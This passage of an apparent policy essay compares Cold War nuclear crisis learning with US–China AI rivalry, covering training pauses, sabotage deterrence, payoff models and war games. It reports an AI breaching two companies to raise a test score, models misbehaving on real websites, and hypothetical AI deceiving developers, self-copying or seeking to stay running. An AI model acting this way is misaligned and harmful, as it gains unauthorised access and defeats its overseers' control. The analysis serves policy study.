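Other nuclear lessons have lasted. Brodie's main conclusions of 1946 survived the hydrogen bomb, and Nye says they still underlie the French and Chinese nuclear strategies. The hotline memorandum has also aged well, because it mentioned no particular weapon and required specific acts, keeping a line open and delivering the messages, that made sense whatever weapons either side had. The Basic Principles of 1972 were vaguer still and did little to restrain anyone, so vague wording was not enough by itself. Rules for AI would probably last longer if they also required specific acts that made sense whatever systems either side had.

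### Help from institutions and from AI

Governments are also better organised than they were in 1945. They have arms control specialists and decades of practice at talking to enemies. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its work helps inform official discussions.

This should shorten the early stages, but the institutions still lack some of the tools they need. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world has neither the technical nor the governance tools to deliberately control the overall pace of AI progress. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Arms control lacked similar tools until satellites let each side count the other's missile launchers.

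AI might speed up the analysis. AI that can do scientific research could probably have identified nuclear winter, and the fire damage that American war plans left out, much sooner than people did. Christiano describes a similar hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while it is being developed, but he thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of success.

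But slow analysis was only part of the nuclear problem. Brodie understood deterrence in 1946, yet Strategic Air Command still produced its 2,164-megaton plan in 1960. Organisations ignored findings that did not suit them, and they could ignore an AI's findings just as easily. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust an American model's advice about how fast China should develop AI.

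### Six weeks

If there is too little time, governments and companies could try to gain more. At least two companies have paused some training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that an AI trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test had breached two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

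Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

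Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because other research continues during the delay. But this is a poor measure of what Amodei was trying to do. Six weeks of better security could be worth a good deal even if the next model were just as powerful and arrived nearly as soon.

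Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that this is far less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in an earlier essay. Their figures are not independent confirmation, because they come from the AI Futures Project's model, which has recently been wrong about the speed of progress.

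Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement with Beijing. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

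How much time the United States can gain by slowing down alone depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. If so, slowing American companies would also slow China by leaving it less to steal, and the United States could slow down by more than its present lead suggests. If Chinese companies can advance as quickly without American technology, the limit is about six to twelve months.

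An extra year would hardly change the chance of learning from a crisis. In the worked example, it raises the average number of crises from 0.34 to 0.46. The extra year could matter more to governments that already wanted an agreement. In July 1963 the test ban negotiators needed only ten days to produce a text, but their governments had been arguing about a ban for years.

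## Would an AI crisis be survivable?

A government can learn from a crisis only if it still has the power to act afterwards. Washington and Moscow both had that power after Berlin, Cuba, the 1973 alert and Able Archer, partly through luck and partly because a nuclear crisis could end without either side winning or losing.

### Why nuclear crises could end in a draw

Three conditions made this possible:

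- Both sides could still retaliate. No crisis cost either of them its nuclear forces, so neither could dictate terms afterwards.
- They could put things back roughly as they had been. Soviet ships carried the missiles home from Cuba, the Americans took the Jupiters out of Turkey, and the tanks at Checkpoint Charlie simply reversed.
- Backing down was not a permanent defeat. Khrushchev's retreat from Cuba was humiliating, but the Soviet Union later caught up in long-range missiles.

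The Soviet ability to retaliate was shakier in 1962 than it later became, but it was enough to restrain Kennedy.

A contest over superintelligence might meet none of these conditions. The winner might be able to disarm the loser. The two sides would find it hard to restore the status quo, because inspectors can count missiles leaving an island but can't confirm that nobody kept a copy of a trained model. A government that stopped while its rival carried on might never catch up. All of this depends on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the rival could no longer resist or retaliate.

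### What a decisive advantage would require

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved in a sudden leap, because other states could match or interrupt gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how both might happen. The leap would come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. The resulting AI might then locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that works. *Superintelligence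 Strategy* distinguishes this "strategic monopoly" from lesser advantages, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces intact.

Others doubt that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off any outside network. An attack that disabled most of its launchers might still leave dozens of warheads. Delaney also distinguishes being able to win from being able to win without heavy losses. A state that could overthrow its rival's government, but might lose several cities doing so, could well decide not to try.

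The disarming strike looks like the weakest part of the case for a decisive advantage, since it would have to work almost perfectly the first time, without a rehearsal. But a government that feared such a strike might act before it knew whether the strike would work.

### When a rival seems close

Suppose American intelligence reports that a Chinese company has fully automated its research and that its progress has suddenly jumped, or Chinese intelligence reports the same about an American company. The government that is behind believes it may be defenceless within months.

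Katzke and Futerman use this situation to argue against people who want the United States to race. They accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage and that governments know it, but conclude from them that racing is self-defeating. A rival who expects to end up at America's mercy has good reason to attack first. If the United States avoids a war, it must then control a system stronger than any army, built too fast to leave much time for safety work. If it manages that too, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would threaten the democracy that racing was meant to defend. Secrecy doesn't help much either, because China could keep up by stealing the research, and preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack.

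They therefore see the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their table of payoffs seems to have two numbers swapped, but the intended version is probably this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

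The conclusion depends on how attractive winning looks. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a government must believe there is at least an even chance that its rival will hold back. The argument is strong against people who advocate a race. It is weaker as a prediction, because it requires both governments to recognise how bad a race would be, and experts disagree about that even within one country.

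Rendall and colleagues have doubts about whether the government that is behind in AI would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over something that looks harmless. The United States set some precedent for restraint in the early 1960s, when it considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

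If leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they are less likely to fight over it and more likely to build it carelessly. Learning about the danger could therefore make war more likely, at least at first. The hydrogen bomb was different because understanding it gave leaders a reason to avoid war.

Both sides will be able to learn from this crisis only if they negotiate a halt, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Cuba. A nuclear war might leave neither side able to learn. If nobody acts and one side's advantage turns out to be real, that side survives but has little reason to learn restraint.

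### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of sabotage could keep the contest from reaching that point. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. They therefore expect other states to disable the project before it finishes. Once every government expects this too, none has much reason to attempt such a project.

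A state would start with spying and move on, if necessary, to secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power, and finally firing missiles at it. Defence would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost up to several hundred billion dollars in total. They also want governments to make the threat safer by agreeing on what each step means, putting data centres far from cities and letting inspectors in.

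If this worked, it would make a draw possible again. A country with a wrecked data centre loses months of work, but it keeps its government and nuclear weapons and can rebuild.

David Abecassis disagrees in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work.) He sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM struggles with most of them:

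- The line is in the wrong place. By the time AI is doing all the research, there may be too little time to respond. A country can also approach that point in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.
- Outsiders can't watch it. MAIM relies on threats to obtain inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.
- Sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers can go back to the last good copy of a model. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached.
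- The prize is too large. A delay won't deter a government that expects to win permanent security, so the attacker would have to threaten something worse, with a greater risk of war.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. In the war games Abecassis has seen, both sides often sabotage each other and carry on more slowly.

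In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence and could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to do so. Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know exactly when to attack.

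Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM was meant as a form of preemption, not a copy of nuclear retaliation, and that it only has to hold for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. They say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that vague warnings can also deter, and that a government can use a small act of sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. Their best point is that governments would be tempted to attack each other over superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

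That is probably true, but the Cold War record supports Mazarr's view that making such attacks routine is dangerous. Moscow feared the Pershing II because it seemed to allow a sudden, crippling blow. MAIM would deliberately keep both sides exposed to something similar, and would also require each government to judge the other's intentions correctly, which the superpowers failed to do in 1961, 1973 and 1983.

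Delaney puts the chance that MAIM happens at about 25 per cent. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The figures are guesses, but MAIM requires all three conditions to hold.

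The two camps give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable and cite the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Mazarr wants to disperse, harden and defend them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience and draw on the Cold War. Both sides can do so because the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected their missiles. A data centre is a little like both, because it may be training a dangerous model while also keeping hospitals and banks running.

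Limited sabotage is nevertheless the crisis most likely to leave both sides able to learn. They might simply learn to hide their projects better.

### An attack that nobody can trace

In another crisis, a power grid fails or a training run collapses, and nobody knows why. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. For the same reason, a company could mistake its own error for a Chinese attack. Other suspects might include a criminal gang, a third country trying to start a fight, or an AI that nobody told to attack, like the one that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

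Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a developer whoever carries it out. That may be right about deterrence, but it doesn't help a president who has to decide whether to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might not know that a hidden cyberattack had disabled its systems, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

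Both governments would probably survive such a crisis if their nuclear forces stayed out of it. But they might never agree on what happened, and each would then learn a lesson from its own version. The shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 had much the same effect, even though everyone knew who had done it.

### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in an AI race. The first two, that a country loses the race or that the race starts a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that people lose control of the AI. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until somebody uses it, a superintelligent AI could pursue aims of its own. It might copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or offer its help to a foreign government.

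Whether anyone could learn from an AI crisis depends almost entirely on its scale. Anthropic's models misbehaved on real websites in 2026, and the company published an account that anyone, including the Chinese government, could read. A failure that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would be terrible, but the American and Chinese governments would survive it. Beyond a certain scale, nobody could correct the mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to get a recursion right, since researchers can't safely test its later stages.

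They also fear that rivalry would make leaders accept a high risk. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. A government that thinks it is about to lose an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more.

### The "suicide region"

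Both governments could understand that danger and still race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how with a formal model of two countries competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. It uses five quantities:

- *V* is what the AI is worth if it works safely.
- *I* is the cost of building it.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
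- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each country.
- *S* is the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. Tan assumes it is close to zero.

The country that deploys first can expect (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. Both include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, because a catastrophe would harm both countries equally. That loss therefore cancels out when a country compares going first with going second.

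For example, take the invented values *V* = 100, *I* = 10, *π* = 80 per cent and *S* = 0. Suppose a warning shot then convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought.

| | Before the warning shot (*D* = 1,000) | After it (*D* = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff from going first | −130 | −330 |
| Expected payoff from going second | −200 | −400 |
| Gain from going first | 70 | 70 |
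| Value of *V* above which going first beats going second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Value of *V* above which going first breaks even | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Both countries expect to lose by deploying, but they expect to lose more by coming second. Tan calls the gap between the last two rows the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects a loss. The warning shot enlarges this region but doesn't change the incentive to go first.

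Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack survives. Its payoff from waiting is roughly zero instead of −200, which is better than the −130 it would get from attacking, so it waits. In this case, a larger *D* makes it more cautious, as deterrence theory predicts.

An article for the Lowy Institute makes the same argument without the algebra. Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. If so, both governments could learn the correct lesson about the danger without becoming any safer.

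The most important assumption behind this result is that the rival will deploy. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given, so the model compares going first only with going second. If neither country deploys, both get zero, which is much better than −130, so two governments that trusted each other to wait would wait. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma again. Fear alone may not stop a race, but fear combined with a reliable way to check on the rival might.

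The model also assumes that the winner takes almost the entire prize. If the loser kept 40 per cent, the prize would have to be worth 62.5, rather than 12.5, before going first became attractive. With an equal split, nobody would have a reason to rush. Tan therefore proposes a treaty to share the gains and a large deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying AI without a safety certificate. Tan admits that no government could probably afford a deposit big enough to solve the problem.

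Another assumption is that a warning shot changes only the estimate of *D*, but it might also make both countries less confident that their AI is safe. If *π* fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the same threshold would double to 25. That would slow the race slightly, but not enough to matter here.

Finally, in the basic model, both countries have the same chance of building AI safely. A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. If it rates its own chance at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, going first seems to cut its expected loss by 10 per cent of *D*, or 100. That is ten times the cost of building the AI, so it would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing. A warning shot that doubled *D* would also double this incentive. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because governments readily blame accidents on the other side's carelessness.

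### If the lead is gradual

All of these arguments weaken if AI gives its owner a slow, uneven advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields years before others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to build what it designed. Katzke and Futerman concede that gradual progress would probably leave rivals roughly equal. Delaney notes that China could keep up by copying or stealing models, though its shortage of chips might hold it back.

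Some RAND researchers think it is a mistake to picture the AI race as a sprint. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* predicts a marathon, in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that even a country that loses the sprint could pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption. If they are right, an early lead in AI could be reversed, as America's lead in missiles was.

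Mazarr was writing early in 2026, and since then there have been signs that AI is speeding up AI research, which makes a very gradual path less likely. These signs are not conclusive, because faster research in a laboratory does not yet give an army the ability to disarm a nuclear power. A decisive advantage seems less likely than those racing for it assume, but still far too likely to ignore.

If Mazarr is right, the United States and China would have a series of AI crises and survive most of them. They would have time to learn from these crises, but they could learn the wrong lessons. India and Pakistan also survived their crises, and each side used some of them to justify being bolder in the next.

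Even then, a government could start a war because it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as facts, but thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently expects a sudden defeat.

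## Ways to learn without a near-disaster

If a crisis over AI might leave one side unable to act afterwards, Washington and Beijing would do better to learn before one happens. "Of course crises are not the only way to learn," Nye wrote in 2011, and he pointed to repeated dealings between rivals and unofficial meetings of experts.

The superpowers learned slowly from repeated dealings, and partly through failure. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) examines three early American attempts to cooperate with Moscow on nuclear risks. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each country fly over the other to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected the idea two weeks later. The second attempt, a joint halt to nuclear testing, lasted nearly three years until Moscow resumed tests in September 1961. In the third, between 1964 and 1966,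 the two governments agreed on a form of nuclear sharing within NATO that gave West Germany no nuclear capability of its own. This agreement opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

McDonnell concludes that such cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders can wait years for the benefit, and cheating is hard to hide. A general agreement to slow down AI would have difficulty meeting all three conditions. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists might do better, since it would not obviously favour either country.

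### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 as meetings of leading scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries. A businessman, Cyrus Eaton, paid for the first one. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

By 1964 some of the Americans had decided that missile defence would speed up the arms race and tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, and they set out to persuade their Soviet colleagues. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that they succeeded and that the Soviet scientists then influenced their government. A 2022 case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests that argument step by step.

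Good evidence supports the first step. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. In between, he met American scientists informally, and two Americans who saw him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind. The conferences mattered mainly because they created the contacts that made smaller meetings possible.

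It is much harder to show that the scientists changed Soviet policy. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits two of them, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade Moscow. *Communicators in the Cold War* goes further, saying the Americans radically changed the Soviet leadership's position. The scientists did have connections to Brezhnev and his colleagues. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the disagreement caught the leaders' attention.

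But there is very little record of scientists putting the case to the leaders directly. The leaders also heard it from American officials, wanted an arms control success, and may have decided that missile defence would not work anyway. According to the case study, it is about equally likely that the scientists were crucial and that the leaders would have agreed to limits without them. It still calls Pugwash a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. That is generous, although an even chance of having helped to produce the 1972 treaty would be enough to make the conferences worthwhile.

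Soviet scientists were still giving this kind of advice after Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983. A committee of them recommended against building a Soviet one. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, they proposed much cheaper countermeasures instead.

### Telling a rival about locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied bases. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan.

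Washington had clearly learned that it was in America's interest for the Soviet Union to keep control of its weapons. What Moscow learned from the speech is less clear. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but it already had a good reason to want them because it had just sent warheads without locks to Cuba.

McNaughton could speak openly because the general idea revealed little. Detailed help would have been riskier, since an engineer has to know how a warhead works to build a lock into it. The recipient may also distrust the help, as Pakistan distrusted American advice. Knowledge about civilian nuclear safety is easier to share. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety after their political opening in the early 1970s, and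 that China was eager to learn.

With AI, safety is harder to separate from capability. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a success. A method that makes an AI follow orders reliably would also make it more useful to an army. The two governments could more safely share warnings, such as how a model got around a restriction, and the general design of safety tests.

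### Proud Prophet

In the summer of 1983 the Pentagon simulated a nuclear war with the Soviet Union in a game called Proud Prophet. Several hundred people took part, and play ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had wanted to run something similar under Kennedy, directed the umpires. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger feared that the other players would behave differently if they knew.

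The war began with a biological attack on Bonn, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered a few small nuclear artillery strikes. The Soviet side responded with nuclear strikes of its own, and both sides moved on to larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger eventually ordered the all-out attack that NATO doctrine called for, and half a billion people died.

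The players had expected the Soviet side to accept a ceasefire after a limited strike. According to the official report on the game, signals that one side thought were clear were "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several ideas as a result, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack.

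If so, this was simple learning by the people best placed to act on it. But the evidence is thin. Censors removed so much of the official report that it no longer gives the findings, and the account of what Weinberger learned rests mainly on Bracken and on Phillip Karber, who helped to create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Both men had reason to think the game mattered. That November, NATO's Able Archer exercise still rehearsed escalation to an all-out nuclear attack, so any lesson had not yet changed the alliance's routines. Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet plans as American experts understood them, so the game could expose muddled thinking in Washington but not show what Moscow would really do.

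The players also had nothing to lose. In 1961, 1962 and 1973 real leaders stopped escalating, whereas the players in Proud Prophet carried on to the end. Perhaps people escalate more readily when nobody will die, or perhaps the real leaders were lucky. We can't tell which from one game.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Several groups now run games about advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on nearly four years of one such game, Intelligence Rising, in which players act as the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. The game's three lead facilitators concluded that governments will always be catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they control the pace or invest in anticipating what comes next. The facilitators also think AI could badly destabilise societies well before it becomes radically transformative.

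RAND's games are much shorter. Ten to sixteen people play members of the US National Security Council for two hours, without preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups that faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading around the world.

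Players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China favoured responses incompatible with those suited to terrorists or a rogue AI. Players wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, but noted that most of the experts work for private companies. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines, and thought the United States had not done the work to produce such a plan. Finding these problems in a game is useful, but Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through real crises and incidents, with games helping officials to prepare.

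Another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), dealt directly with rivalry. Six groups heard that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then said it had got there first and asked for government help. Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if it made relations with China somewhat less stable. Those who worried more about safety leaned towards an understanding with Beijing.

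This suggests that players' recommendations came largely from what they already believed. A president might still benefit from knowing that advisers disagree because they have different views of how much being first is worth. But the result is weak evidence that the game changed anyone's mind. Showing that would require asking players about their beliefs before the game, just after it and some months later.

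Other exercises have involved more senior people:

- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe ten games with 119 officials, analysts and specialists, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic.
- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France in the role of cabinet ministers. Criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.
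- CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full day of scenarios that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. It urged governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios at once.

By late 2025 RAND had run its scenarios 52 times, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. That is about 27 player hours a game, less than one person's working week. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Short games can reach far more officials than Proud Prophet did, but they leave little time for the exhaustion and confusion that affected real decisions in 1962 and 1973.

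Most of these games also include officials from only one side. If Chinese officials played alongside Americans, each government could see how the other reads its signals, which is closer to shared learning. But either side might act a part to mislead the other.

An accurate war game may also fail to change policy. In the 1960s the Pentagon ran the Sigma games on Vietnam, with players including Bundy and LeMay. According to the Hoover Institution, the games predicted years in advance that the war could require 500,000 American troops and would cause great discontent at home. President Johnson, who unlike Weinberger in 1983 had not played, escalated the war anyway.

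### Unofficial talks with China

AI's closest equivalent to Pugwash may be the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on red lines for AI. For example, AI should not help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University deals more with military uses.

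These meetings show that some experts in both countries hold similar views, but it is less clear what the talks have added. Pugwash made a difference partly because Soviet scientists could otherwise follow the American debate only through articles about American interests. Chinese and American AI researchers already read each other's papers and attend the same conferences, so they need a special dialogue more to build trust than to exchange information.

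The case study of Pugwash found that unofficial talks depend on good access to decision-makers and on leaders already wanting an agreement. American scientists in the 1960s also had a fairly precise proposal, a limit on missile defence. AI scientists disagree more about the danger, and for most of the proposed red lines, nobody yet knows how to check whether a developer has crossed them.

### Planning without a forecast

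Governments can also prepare without agreeing on which crisis is most likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual method of ranking risks by likelihood and harm and preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

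One proposal is to start with what a government would have to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to make the computers' owner shut the model down.

The method has three steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios. The proposal covers loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. Within each class it varies three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations.
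2. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
3. Choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

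In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a model already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities tested, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

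Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on these rankings, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The method is more promising than the rankings because Washington and Beijing could each use it without first settling how dangerous AI is, which experts have failed to do. But somebody would still have to pay for the capabilities and practise using them.

### Harm in small doses

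Nye pointed out that cyber defenders can learn from constant attacks because each one does little harm. But he added that nobody had yet seen a full cyber war. The attacks on Estonia and Georgia and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges gave only hints of how two states might escalate or how one failure might cause others.

AI incidents can also be small, and companies have learned from them. OpenAI paused its training after a model broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after the October incidents. Both companies changed their methods but kept the goal of building more capable AI, which is the company equivalent of simple learning.

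We can learn much less from small incidents about how often a very large one will happen. If catastrophes occur at random and at a constant rate, as in the earlier calculation about crises, a year without one rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about three a year (*e* raised to minus 3 is about 5 per cent), however many minor incidents occurred. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI changes too quickly for even the last few years to be a reliable guide.

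Investigators can learn more by studying how incidents happen than by counting them. This works best when small and large failures have the same causes. A model that works around a restriction on a police website may well do the same on a power company's network, and fixing the fault would help in both cases. But a model that could cause a catastrophe by deceiving its developers might cause no small incidents first, because it would have reason to behave well until it could succeed.

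Databases of AI incidents could also be more useful. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these databases sort failures by cause and harm but don't record what would have prevented them. They also miss failures that companies don't disclose, and an AI company that reports every minor failure may look more dangerous than a competitor that reports none.

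## The US–China AI incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, even though companies have commercial reasons to hide AI failures and governments have military ones. The two countries have not yet had a crisis over AI, so this is a rare chance to watch rivals set up a way to handle crises before they need it, although there is little to observe so far.

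### From Geneva to Washington

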